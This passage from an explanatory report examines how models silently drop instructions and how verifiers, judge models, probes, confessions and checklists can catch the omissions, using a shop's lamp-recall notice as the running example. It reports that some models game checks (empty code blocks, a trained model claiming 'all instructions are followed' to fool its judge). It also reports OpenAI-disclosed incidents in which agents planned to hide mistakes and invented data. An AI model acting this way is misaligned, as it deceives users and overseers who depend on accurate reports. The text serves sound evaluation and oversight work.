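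For a silent drop to be harder to detect than a refusal, the constraint also has to depend on meaning. A program can check a word limit or a forbidden word more reliably than most detectors can recognise a hedged refusal, but it can't reliably check the refund term or whether a summary is faithful.

Rare misses are harder to find than frequent ones. If the model left something out of every second notice, the manager would soon check them all. Rare misses also mean that most of the checker's warnings are false alarms. If the model in the worked example missed each constraint 1% of the time instead of 5%, only 21% of the flags would be right, and people might well stop reading them. Even when given both versions of the document, the models in *AbsenceBench* tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that scattered gaps are harder to find than several missing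 lines in a row.

Long responses take more time to check, at least for people and judge models. In *AbsenceBench*, scores were clearly lower on longer poems, though length had little effect for number sequences and code. A refusal is usually short and easy to see, no matter how long the requested document would have been.

Length and rarity matter much less when a program can check the text against a written list from the shop, since it can search 10,000 words for "defect" as reliably as 100. They matter a great deal for a 40-page product manual that must mention one exception to the warranty. In the lamp notice, a manager with the prompt in hand could find both silent drops in a minute or two, but would first need a reason to look.

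## How well programs and judge models find missed instructions

A shop that produces hundreds of notices can't ask a manager to compare each one with its prompt, so it would want to automate the comparison. The process has five steps:

1. Extract every constraint from the prompt.
2. Turn each constraint into one or more yes-or-no questions.
3. Assign each question to a verifier or a judge model.
4. Run the checks on the response.
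5. Report a result for each constraint and one for the whole response.

Any of these steps can lose a constraint, and the final report may give no sign of the loss.

### Extracting the constraints

The original lamp prompt lists its six requirements, so a program could extract them line by line. Real requests often look more like this:

> Can you write a notice about the desk lamp with the switch that overheats? It goes on the small board by the till, so 100 words at most, in three paragraphs. Make sure it has the phrase "unplug the lamp". Legal would rather we didn't use the word "defect". Customers get 60 days to claim a refund. And end with a question, so that people talk to the staff.

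The message sets the same six constraints, but two are easy to miss. "Legal would rather" sounds like a mild preference, and the sentence about refunds isn't phrased as an instruction. If the extractor treats the 60 days as background, only five constraints remain. The original 109-word notice meets four of those five, so its per-constraint rate rises from 67% to 80%. If the model then cuts the notice to 100 words, the notice passes every check, and no later step can find the missing refund term.

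The best evidence on extraction comes from *AdvancedIF* (2025), in which He, Li and colleagues at Meta trained a model to read a prompt and write a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a response should meet. Compared with rubrics that human experts had written for the same prompts, the model's rubrics had an F1 score of 0.639 before training and 0.790 after it.

They don't report precision and recall separately. If the two were equal, the trained model missed 21% of the experts' criteria, and with this F1 it can't have missed more than about 35%. Some of the mismatches may be harmless, since two people can divide the same request differently, and a language model did the matching. Even so, the losses at this step multiply with the later ones:

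share of misses found = share of constraints extracted × share of their misses caught

If the extractor finds 79% of constraints and the checker catches 80% of the misses among them, the whole process finds 63% of misses.

For the benchmark, He and colleagues had each prompt's writer also write its rubric, which other people then reviewed. The shop could do the same. A six-line list takes a few minutes to write, and the shop can reuse it for every notice from the same prompt.

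The list also has to cover instructions outside the latest message. In 736 of AdvancedIF's 1,645 test conversations, the rubric covers instructions carried over from earlier turns. In another 507, it covers a system prompt, and these rubrics average almost ten criteria. An extractor that reads only the last message would miss many of these instructions.

### Writing yes-or-no questions

The refund constraint becomes the question "Does the notice state that customers have 60 days to claim a refund?" Other constraints need a decision from the shop. For example, a search for "defect" would also flag "defective", and only the shop knows whether its lawyers object to that word too.

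InFoBench, a 2024 test, was an early example of this method. It has 500 prompts with an average of 4.5 requirements each, and a judge model answers a yes-or-no question about each requirement. Its score, the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio, is the same as the per-constraint rate. According to Vasileva, GPT-4 scored about 89%.

A rubric question that contains several conditions can hide a missed instruction. In an example from AdvancedIF, a user asked for a hiking guide in sections, with each trail's name in a bold, italic and underlined header, and the rubric covered all of this with one question. The response had sections and bold headers but no italics or underlining, so the human annotator answered no. A developer who sees only that "no" can't tell which part failed, and a less careful judge might see the bold text and answer yes.

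Splitting the question into four would show where the response failed, but it would also change the score from zero out of one to two out of four. Per-constraint rates from different tests are therefore hard to compare, but the whole-prompt rate doesn't depend on how finely the developer divides the request.

Some criteria can't be judged reliably. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, removed about 6% of the criteria in their source material as ambiguous or impossible to verify. One type required the "most up-to-date" information without specifying a date. The shop would have similar trouble checking "Sound professional".

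### What verifiers let through

Verifiers can check five of the six lamp constraints, but the refund term needs a judge model. A verifier applies only its written rule, which may require less than the shop wants. For example, a search for "unplug the lamp" would accept "There is no need to unplug the lamp", and a check for a final question mark would accept a notice that ends with "OK?"

Vasileva looked for such loopholes by auditing the responses that had passed her verifiers. One constraint required blocks of code, but in 82.4% of the passes the blocks were empty, with nothing between the opening and closing markers. The share of passes with empty blocks ranged from 50.7% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Models passed this constraint 67% of the time overall, so rejecting empty blocks would have cut the pass rate to about 12%.

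She interprets this as a mechanical shortcut that models take when they have many instructions to follow. The test may be partly responsible, because it asks for short essays on topics such as renewable energy, where there is no obvious code to include. An empty code block is a fairly sensible response to a pointless instruction. The finding is more worrying for a company that needs the content but checks only that the block is there.

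Another constraint required the word counts of the sentences to read the same forwards and backwards. In 19.4% of the responses that passed, the model had copied its sentences in reverse order, which guarantees a match. Llama 3.1 405B did this in 83.3% of its passes, and the Claude models did it in at most 8%. In ten cases, a model got around a ban on repeated words by writing characters as code sequences, so the checking program counted a repeated word as a new one.

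Vasileva expects these gaps to be easy to close, and none of them changes her main results. A stricter rule can still leave a smaller gap. For example, if the rule forbids empty code blocks, a model could put one meaningless line in the block. When a constraint has a purpose, the shop could use a judge model alongside the verifier. The program would search for "unplug the lamp", and the judge would decide whether the notice tells customers to do so.

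Partial credit can also make models seem to follow an instruction they usually break. On the ban on repeated words, the models in Vasileva's study had an average partial score of 78.6% but fully met the constraint only 28.4% of the time.

A low pass mark, such as the 0.5 that Purpura and colleagues use in MOSAIC, has a similar effect. If the length score fell in proportion to the excess, the 109-word notice would score 0.91 against its 100-word limit and pass. Partial scores help a developer see how close a model came, but the pass mark for a word limit should be 1.

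### How judges inflate scores

Sending every question to a judge model is simpler than writing verifiers, but the judge can overlook a large share of the missed instructions. Harada and colleagues compared the two methods on their writing tasks, where a program can check every instruction. They used GPT-4o as the judge and gave it no worked examples. GPT-4o probably also wrote the responses, because the program's scores match those reported for that model.

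| Instructions in the prompt | Whole-prompt rate, by program | Whole-prompt rate, by GPT-4o | Flawed responses that GPT-4o passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.4% | 81.5% | At least 57% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 65.7% | At least 56% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. With ten instructions, the judge passed 65.7% of responses, but only 21.3% followed all ten. At least 44.4% of all responses therefore passed despite missing an instruction, which is at least 56% of the 78.7% that missed any.

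Harada and colleagues conclude that the judge inflates scores more as instructions are added, and the gap does grow from 24 points with five instructions to 44 with ten. But the judge passed at least the same share of flawed responses in both cases, and the gap grew because longer prompts gave it more flawed responses to pass. The judge should have done better on the longer prompts, since each flawed response gave it more misses to notice. By the program's count, there were about 1.9 misses per flawed response with ten instructions and 1.3 with five.

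GPT-4o dates from 2024, and many of these instructions involve counting, which suits a program much better than a judge model. The results are a strong argument against using a judge to check a word limit, but weaker evidence about constraints that depend on meaning.

MOSAIC's judge, GPT-4o mini, passed about 94% of responses on average across the eight constraints it checked. Its agreement with the two human annotators was 0.82 and 0.83. If those figures are the share of matching verdicts, and the annotated sample had a similar pass rate, each annotator must have failed at least 11% of the responses that the judge passed. The near-perfect scores that every model received for clarity and consistency may partly reflect a lenient judge.

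### Newer judges on single constraints

Tests from 2026 check judge models one constraint at a time. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) used 141 prompts with 653 constraints, drawn from InFoBench and ComplexBench. A small Qwen model wrote the responses, because a stronger one would have made too few mistakes to be useful. Human annotators then labelled each constraint as met, partly met or missed.

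Even with the small model, 555 of the 653 constraints were met, so a judge that always answered "met" would be right 85.0% of the time. The most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 85.8% of the time. Eight of the 11 judges tested, counting models with and without reasoning separately, scored below 85.0%. Each of those eight mislabelled more met constraints than the number of unmet constraints it labelled correctly.

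Judge models can still be useful, since a judge that always answers "met" never catches a missed instruction. Averaging the F1 scores for the three labels is a fairer measure because it gives the rare labels as much weight as the common one. On this measure, always answering "met" would score 0.31, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning had the best result, 0.637.

The judges did worst on partly met constraints, which they called "met" more often than "partly met". The lamp notice only partly meets its refund constraint, since it promises a full refund but leaves out the 60 days. A judge could easily give it credit for covering refunds.

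Peng and colleagues report much better results for judges of research reports and of coding agents' work records. They tested 18 models on 2,458 questions, each about one criterion, and scored them by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of met criteria passed + share of missed criteria caught)

The best judge models were about as accurate as people. On the reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7%, while human annotators averaged 94.5% when compared with the final labels. On the coding records, which are about seven times as long, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% and the annotators averaged 90.5%. The small Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.6% on the reports, barely above the 50% that a judge gets by always answering yes.

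Gemini 3.1 Pro did well in Peng and colleagues' test, but in Lee and colleagues' test it did only slightly better than answering "met" every time. The scores aren't directly comparable, but the tests' designs probably explain much of the difference. Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous criteria and asked for a yes or no about one criterion at a time. Lee and colleagues gave the judge the whole list at once and asked it to distinguish "partly met" from the other two labels. Peng and colleagues also found that combining criteria in one request saves money but makes the judge less accurate. Asking repeatedly and taking the majority verdict helped, though each extra vote helped less than the one before.

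A judge model can answer even a single clear question wrongly when the response does something else well. In one example, a hidden system prompt tells a coding assistant never to reveal secret keys or mention this rule. When a user asks for a key, the assistant refuses but cites the rule. The judge is asked whether the assistant avoided revealing its system prompt, and it answers yes because the assistant protected the key.

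Judge models are also inconsistent. When Lee and colleagues asked the same question five times, GPT-5.2 with reasoning gave differing verdicts on 14.7% of constraints, compared with 2.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning. Haiku's labels were no better overall, however, and a consistent judge can still miss the same dropped instruction every time.

A constraint can also go unchecked because the judge's reply is unreadable. Reordering or reformatting the judge's prompt changed 10.5% of Llama 3.2 3B's verdicts, or 27.6% if replies that the program couldn't read count as changes. The shop's software should record a constraint with an unreadable verdict as unchecked. If it only counts reported misses, the constraint passes by default.

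### Judges that reward false claims

AdvancedIF uses a judge model, o3-mini, for all its checks, including those on length and spelling. A response passes only if it meets every criterion. GPT-5, the best model tested in late 2025, passed 77.9% of the time on average, with 86.9% on single messages and 72.8% on system prompts.

He et al. compared judge models' verdicts with human verdicts on a separate set of responses. The F1 score was 0.723 for o3-mini and 0.515 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Training on human-labelled checks raised the Llama judge's F1 to 0.728, but it and o3-mini still disagreed with people fairly often.

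They then used the judge's verdicts as a reward to train another model to follow instructions. Early on, the model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the judge into giving higher scores. The researchers say they solved the problem with the trained judge and two extra criteria, one of which requires a clean response without things like "very verbose self-evaluation".

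The finished model met every criterion in 58.1% of AdvancedIF's prompts, up from 51.4%. Its score on IFEval, the only one of He et al.'s three tests that programs score, rose from 89.9% to 90.0%. They note that leading models already score near the top of IFEval, which left little room to improve. But this also means no program has confirmed the AdvancedIF gain, and a model trained to satisfy one judge model may have partly learned to produce what another rates highly.

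The shop can avoid the simplest version of this problem by removing any claim of success before the judge reads the notice.

### Planting known violations

Published results may not apply to the shop's constraints or its choice of judge. It can measure its own checker by planting violations, starting with a notice that a person has confirmed meets all six constraints:

> The switch on some Marlow desk lamps can overheat. If you own one, please unplug the lamp and stop using it.
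>
> You have 60 days from today to return it to any of our shops for a full refund. You don't need a receipt.
>
> Our staff can also fit a new switch free of charge. Would you like us to tell you when one is in stock?

The shop then makes copies that each break one constraint, and others with a harmless change that breaks none.

| Constraint | Checker | Planted violation | Harmless change |
|---|---|---|---|
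| At most 100 words | Verifier | Extend the notice to 101 words | Extend it to exactly 100 |
| "unplug the lamp" | Verifier and judge | Write "unplug it" or "don't unplug the lamp" | Put the phrase in bold |
| No "defect" | Verifier | Add "because of a defect" | Add "we detected the fault in May" |
| Three paragraphs | Verifier | Join the last two | Add an extra blank line between two |
| 60 days for refunds | Judge | Delete the term, change it to 90, or apply it to repairs | Write "Bring it back within 60 days for a full refund" |
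| Ends with a question | Verifier | Swap the last two sentences | Reword the question |

For each constraint, the shop computes two rates:

catch rate = planted violations flagged / all planted violations

false-alarm rate = compliant copies flagged / all compliant copies

A flag counts as a detection only if it identifies the violated constraint. If a copy lacks the refund term but the checker flags its length, which is acceptable, the checker has missed the violation and raised a false alarm.

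The shop needs a separate catch rate for each constraint, because a checker that catches every forbidden word but never catches a missing refund term would average 50% across the two. The false-alarm rate matters just as much, because when misses are rare, even a low rate produces many wrong flags.

A verifier gives the same answer every time, so a few well-chosen copies are enough to test it. Testing a judge takes many more. If a judge catches 40 of 50 planted violations, its measured catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 67% and 89%. The copies should also come from several different notices, or the test will only measure how well the judge performs on one text.

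A person has to review the edited copies, because an edit can accidentally break a second constraint. Lee and colleagues had a model make 282 harmless variations of their responses, and human reviewers kept 201. Most of the rejected variations came from responses whose constraints were too tight to allow any meaningful change.

Canaverde and colleagues ran a similar test before choosing the judge for their long conversations. They paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks at random and had Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 write responses that either met or violated the constraint. The judge they chose caught nearly all the violations, but the test may overstate its accuracy, because deliberate violations are probably more obvious than accidental ones. Judges missed most of the subtler omissions that Fox and colleagues planted in medical notes.

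The shop should therefore add real failures to its test as it finds them. It should also start some tests from the original message rather than from a finished list of constraints. Otherwise, the catch rate will look good even if the extractor never finds the 60 days.

### Giving credit for disclosure

All of these checks would treat a notice that discloses the missing refund term the same as one that doesn't. The checker could distinguish them with a fourth label, "missed and disclosed", alongside met, partly met and missed. For every constraint that isn't fully met, it would also determine whether the response discloses the failure.

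A remark should count as disclosing a missed instruction only if it is specific and true. For example, "This runs nine words over your limit" qualifies, but "This may not meet all your requirements" is too vague. If vague warnings counted, a model could add one to every response and none of its missed instructions would be recorded as silent drops.

The checker should also test the constraints on the notice alone, so that it doesn't count a remark below the notice as a fourth paragraph, but look for disclosures in everything the manager receives. The table shows how it would count the six lamp constraints, treating partly met ones as missed.

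| Response | Met | Missed silently | Missed and disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original notice | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| The notice, introduced as "under 100 words" | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| The notice, with a remark about its length | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| The notice, with remarks about its length and the refund term | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| "I can't write safety notices." | 0 | 0 | 6 |

All four versions of the notice have a per-constraint rate of 67%, because admitting that an instruction was missed doesn't satisfy it. The refusal no longer gets credit for being short and avoiding the word "defect".

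AdvancedIF, MCJudgeBench and the test by Peng and colleagues don't label whether a response discloses a missed instruction. *Silent Arbitration* and Zahraei and colleagues recorded disclosure, but only for conflicting roles and summaries. So nobody knows how reliably a judge would recognise an admission that, say, a refund term is missing. The shop could find out by adding true remarks to some of its flawed copies and false ones, such as "all six requirements met", to others.

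AdvancedIF's rubric may also conflict with the new label, because a judge could easily read its criterion against self-evaluation as a ban on any remark about the response, even an honest one. A developer who adopts this criterion should exempt short, accurate reports of a missed constraint.

Sometimes the model's remark reports a missed instruction that the checker didn't find. Either the checker overlooked it or the model is wrong about its own notice, so a person should check the notice before the shop posts it.

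## Whether the model can report what it left out

The model that wrote the lamp notice could be a convenient checker because it already has both the prompt and the text. But to tell the shop that the notice runs nine words over, it has to hold some information about the miss, be able to state it when asked, and volunteer it when not asked. A model can manage one of these and fail at the next. In the test of opposing roles, for example, models acknowledged the conflict more often when asked directly than while doing a task.

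If the model fails to report an omission because it doesn't have an accurate count of its words, the shop needs a program that counts them. If the model has the information but doesn't report it, a different prompt or training reward may be enough.

### Looking for a miss inside the model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, the model's *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that tries to predict something about the model from those numbers. To build one for word limits, a researcher would collect many responses, record the activations for each, label each response as within the limit or over it, and fit a set of weights *w* and a constant *b*:

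estimated probability that the constraint is met = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of activations, and σ again converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researcher then tests the probe on examples not used to fit it. The usual score is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen compliant response gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen response with a miss. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

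In *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?* (2024), Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues trained such probes on four small models, using prompts with one instruction each. The probes predicted compliance with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.88 on tasks they hadn't seen, but were close to chance on new kinds of instruction. A probe trained on required keywords could therefore predict whether the model would include a keyword in a new piece of writing, but couldn't reliably predict whether it would keep to a word limit. This is evidence against a general internal signal that an instruction has been missed, at least in these models.

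The direction the probes found in the activations was also more closely related to the prompt's phrasing than to the task's difficulty. Compliance rose more when Heo and colleagues shifted the activations along that direction than when they shifted them at random, so the models do seem to use it. But it may only indicate whether a prompt is worded in a way the model handles well, not whether the model missed an instruction.

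Even a successful probe has other limits as evidence. It may read the activations before the model has written anything, in which case it predicts an omission rather than detecting one. It may also do little better than a guess based on averages. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, used probes to predict which of five ingredients a model would leave out of a recipe. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time, but a rule that used only how often the model left out each ingredient was right 77.4% of the time. The probe clearly beat that rule for only two ingredients, soy sauce and sugar.

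A failed probe isn't conclusive either, because information can affect the output in a form that the probe can't decode. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites work by Nadaf on 72 combinations of task and model. In five of them, a set of activations changed what the model wrote even though three methods failed to read the answer from it.

### What stated confidence is worth

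The simplest alternative is to ask the model. In *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?*, Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had four small models answer IFEval's prompts and then rate, from 0 to 9, how confident they were that they had followed the instructions. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.53, so they were almost useless for telling compliant answers from noncompliant ones.

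One reason is that the models gave credit for good writing. GPT-4 rated how well each answer did the underlying task, and the researchers compared those ratings with the confidence of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2:

| Answer | Average stated confidence, 0 to 9 |
|---|---|
| Well written, instruction followed | 7.53 |
| Well written, instruction missed | 7.42 |
| Poorly written, instruction followed | 7.00 |
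| Poorly written, instruction missed | 6.64 |

Llama gave a higher confidence rating to a good answer that missed the instruction than to a weak one that followed it. Such a rating would be most misleading for a response like a fluent lamp notice that omits the 60-day term.

Heo, Xiong and colleagues then built a cleaner test using only well-written responses. GPT-4 wrote some responses that complied, some with obvious misses and some with subtle ones, all of similar length so that length could not be used to tell them apart. In one example, a résumé had to contain the words "friends" and "Hanson". The obvious miss had neither word, and the subtle one had only "Hanson". Another set used responses that several models had written naturally. The table compares the AUROC of each model's stated confidence with that of a probe on the same model.

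| Model | Obvious misses, stated | Obvious misses, probe | Subtle misses, stated | Subtle misses, probe | Natural responses, stated | Natural responses, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

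The researchers interpret the probes' lead as a sign that a model's internal states contain information the model can't express. But the comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on hundreds of labelled examples while the models were asked a single question. The lead mostly disappears on subtle misses, which are the ones a shop most needs help with, and neither method does much better there than guessing. If the activations contain information about subtle misses, these probes couldn't find it.

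In this second test, the models were also mostly rating text that another model had written, so it measured their ability to check text more than their self-knowledge. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a leading 2026 model would do.

One informative exception was a ban on punctuation. The models obeyed it only 10% to 24% of the time, yet their confidence distinguished compliant from non-compliant responses relatively well. Heo, Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models partly recognised the failure but couldn't overcome the habit of punctuating. If so, the models could have told the user that they had broken the ban.

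Stated confidence works much better on trivia. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models from different families 100 questions and got AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. Those scores rest on only nine wrong answers from one model and eight from the other. Rewording the request for confidence without changing its meaning also reversed 4% to 9% of decisions about whether to trust an answer, using a threshold of 0.8. The gap with IFEval is still large, probably in part because the models are newer, but the tasks also differ. Confidence in a trivia answer can come from how firmly the model remembers a fact, whereas confidence in a word count is uninformative unless the model counts.

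### Describing its own rules and habits

A model may follow a rule well and still be unable to name it. Agarwal trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar, and never stated the rule. One version learned by imitating recipes with the ingredients replaced, and another was rewarded for leaving them out. In both versions, the share of dishes for which the model chose none of the five rose from 4% to about 90%. But when asked which ingredients it would avoid that a traditional chef would use, the model named an average of 0.16 of the five after imitation and 0.07 after reward training.

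The untrained model had named 0.48, but it had no rule to report, so the fall doesn't show a loss of self-knowledge. The training seems to have suppressed the words themselves, and a model that hardly ever writes "butter" can't list butter among the things it avoids. When asked what a professional chef would put in a dish, the untrained model correctly named at least one of the five for 93% of dishes, while the trained versions did so for 36% and 14%.

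Agarwal nevertheless concludes that the model has access to its constraints, because the model's statements about which ingredients it would use predicted its recipes 87.8% of the time, better than any probe. That figure can't come from the successfully trained models. If about 90% of the model's recipes contained none of the five ingredients, it would have left out garlic at least that often, but in the same data it did so only 19% of the time. The data probably describe the untrained model, or a third version that failed to learn the rule, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

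The lamp shop's six requirements are in the prompt, so the model can copy them out. But a company that has trained its rules into a model can't count on the model to recite them, and would have to keep its own list.

Asking a model about its general habits doesn't help much either. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models an abstract description of a situation and asked how they would behave. The correlation between their answers and their actual behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.22 when the models only had to choose which of two situations was more likely to produce the behaviour, and it was 0.16 when the question was about AI assistants in general. The models also understated their own harmful behaviour, but most of that bias disappeared when the question was about AI assistants in general. So asking a model "Do you ever leave things out?" will mostly get a stock answer about AI.

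Training can improve a model's predictions of its own behaviour. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict what they would do in hypothetical situations, and they predicted this better than other models trained on the same data. That suggests the models have some access to information about themselves that an outside observer lacks, but a model that can predict how it usually behaves still hasn't checked the notice it just wrote.

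### Training models to confess

In 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write a separate confession after the main answer. For the lamp notice, a good confession would be "The notice has 109 words, not 100, and it doesn't give the 60-day limit." *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that the reward for an honest confession did not depend on how well the model had done the task, and that the trained models confessed to most of their misbehaviour.

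Separate grading matters because an admission in the answer itself can cost the model marks, as in the earlier example of a hurried grader. Take two notices that both lack the refund term. If the answer's grader never sees the confession, both answers earn the same. Suppose that a confession naming the missing term earns 1, since a grader can easily confirm it. A confession that reports full compliance earns 1 − *q* on average, where *q* is the chance that the confession's grader finds the miss without help. The advantage of honesty is then:

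1 − (1 − *q*) = *q*

With *q* at 30%, the honest confession earns 0.3 more. The advantage is positive unless *q* is zero, whereas under combined grading silence could earn more even when the grader caught many misses. This is a simplified version of the method, but it shows that confession training is likely to be weak on any kind of miss that graders never find, because the model earns as much by denying it as by admitting it.

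Honesty learned on easy cases may spread to harder ones. *Split Personality Training* describes another method, by Li and colleagues, in which models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also admitted hidden objectives that other training had given them. But a model can't admit a mistake it hasn't detected. If it miscounts its 109-word notice as 98 words, it will honestly report that it met the limit. Confession training should therefore help more with a silent override, where the model chose to write 90 days, than with a miscount.

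A model that rarely fails to admit what it did may still confess to things it didn't do. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked ordinary models about traits that nobody had trained them to have, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. Llama 3.3 70B confessed to four such traits on 17.5% to 20% of the questions about them, while two Qwen models did so on 0% to 2.5%. Some of Llama's confessions may have been true, because language models do invent citations without being trained to.

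The rate of false reports would matter a great deal to a shop that relied on the model to report its misses. If a model misses 5% of its constraints and reports 90% of those misses, but also reports 20% of the constraints it met as missed, only 19% of the misses it reports are real. If it wrongly reports only 1% of the constraints it met, 83% are real.

Confession training changes the weights the model uses for its ordinary answers, so it could in principle make those answers worse. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by training honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays switched off while the model writes its answer. Developers can then train the adapter to report possible omissions more readily without affecting the answer, although taking this too far would produce more false confessions.

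### Asking for a compliance checklist

The shop could get a report without special training by asking the model to end each response with a list of the six requirements, each marked with a tick or a cross. The model then has to mark every requirement, so the report doesn't depend on whether it would have mentioned a missed one without being asked.

The ticks are useful only if the model checks the notice, and the poor results for stated confidence suggest that it may not. The model that He and colleagues trained learned to claim success because its judge rewarded such claims. But the gains from self-correction in Vasileva's test suggest that some models can find some of their own misses.

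Suppose that a model misses each of ten constraints 5% of the time, ticks every constraint it met, and also ticks 70% of those it missed. A response with ten ticks would still contain at least one miss 30% of the time:

1 − (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.70))¹⁰ ≈ 30%

Without a checklist, the figure would be 40%. The checklist has caught some omissions, but a manager who takes ten ticks as proof that the notice follows every instruction is worse off than one who reads the notice without a checklist.

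A better checklist would require the model to quote its evidence. For the refund term, the model would have to quote the words that state it, report that they're missing, or quote something that plainly doesn't mention 60 days. The manager then only has to compare one line with one requirement. Quoting probably works less well for a forbidden word, since the model can't quote the absence of "defect", but a program can check for that word anyway.

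For length, the shop can ask the model how many words it wrote and compare the answer with a program's count. *LIFEBench* (2025) includes a similar experiment to test whether models that miss a length instruction can correctly report how much they have written. A model that reports 98 words for a 109-word notice has miscounted, while one that reports 109 and still marks the limit as met has filled in the checklist incorrectly.

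### What visible reasoning leaves out

Many models write out some reasoning before they answer, which may help an overseer spot a dropped instruction. In one of the experiments above, agents usually mentioned the rule they broke. But a model can mention a rule without admitting that its answer breaks it, and its reasoning can also omit the departure from the instructions entirely.

Zahraei and colleagues asked models to reason before summarising documents, then sorted the reasoning by how it led to an unfaithful summary.

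| What the reasoning contains | What an overseer could learn from it |
|---|---|
| It calls the claim false and announces that the summary will flag this. | A change is coming. |
| It discusses structure or style and never whether the claim is true. | Nothing. |
| It argues that the source is misinformation and then declines to report the claim. | The model disapproves of the source, but the reasoning looks like responsible caution. |
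| It decides that the document is fiction. | The summary will treat the source as fiction. |
| It solves the problem independently and adopts its own answer. | The answer may not be the source's. |
| It commits to a faithful summary, and the summary is unfaithful anyway. | The opposite of what happened. |

GPT-4o's most common failure left no sign in its reasoning for an overseer to find. In the lamp example, the model would plan a calm opening and three short paragraphs, never mention the refund term, and then write 90 days. Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning more often treated the source as misinformation, in 65.1% of cases overall and 96.7% on social safety topics. An overseer would see a careful safety judgement and might not notice that it had replaced the summary. DeepSeek-V3 reasoned neutrally and reported the claim in 81.3% of cases.

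Asking for reasoning can also make the answer worse. When summarising documents that contradicted its beliefs, Llama 3.1 70B was faithful 69.6% of the time without reasoning and 54.3% with it. Claude's rate fell from 66.7% to 10.3%, often because it treated the document as parody or a thought experiment. With reasoning, it also treated true claims as suspect and reported only 42.4% of them faithfully. Smaller models tended to add hedges and explicit disclaimers instead. Reasoning may not affect compliance with a word limit in the same way, but a company can't assume that adding reasoning for oversight leaves the answer unchanged.

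### OpenAI's disclosure of September 2026

In some cases a model has written down both the problem and its intention to hide it. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September 2026, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote summaries during a task so that it could continue the work from them later. Some of these summaries contained instructions to conceal mistakes from the user.

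The Romanian news agency Mediafax describes two examples in *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri*. In one, an agent that couldn't find certain historical data proposed inventing plausible values and telling the user only if asked. In the other, an agent noticed that some sources weren't the versions their labels indicated, and instructed its continuation not to mention it.

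Unlike a model that loses count at the hundredth word, these agents had the information and could put it into words, but they planned to withhold it. Ignorance therefore cannot explain every silent drop. In another report, an unreleased model failed to obtain revenue figures, made them up, and claimed that they came from the website the user had specified. OpenAI took ten days to discover the incident.

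It is unclear how common this is. Mediafax reports that OpenAI detected such concealment in 2.15% of the monitored summaries from GPT-5.6 Sol's training and in 0.27% of those from the training of its successor, GPT-6 Astra. These percentages cover only the concealment that monitoring detected, and only in summaries written during training, not in answers to users. Astra's lower figure may mean that it hid less, or that it wrote down less of its intentions. OpenAI cautions that the incidents it disclosed are individual cases and don't measure how often its models behave this way. The incidents came largely from development and testing, according to Martin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*.

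The agent that planned to invent data meant to keep quiet only "unless asked", so a direct question might have exposed it. The lamp shop could routinely ask whether the model had invented, changed or left out anything in the notice. The agent with the mislabelled sources had no "unless asked" exception in its note, and a question might have revealed nothing.
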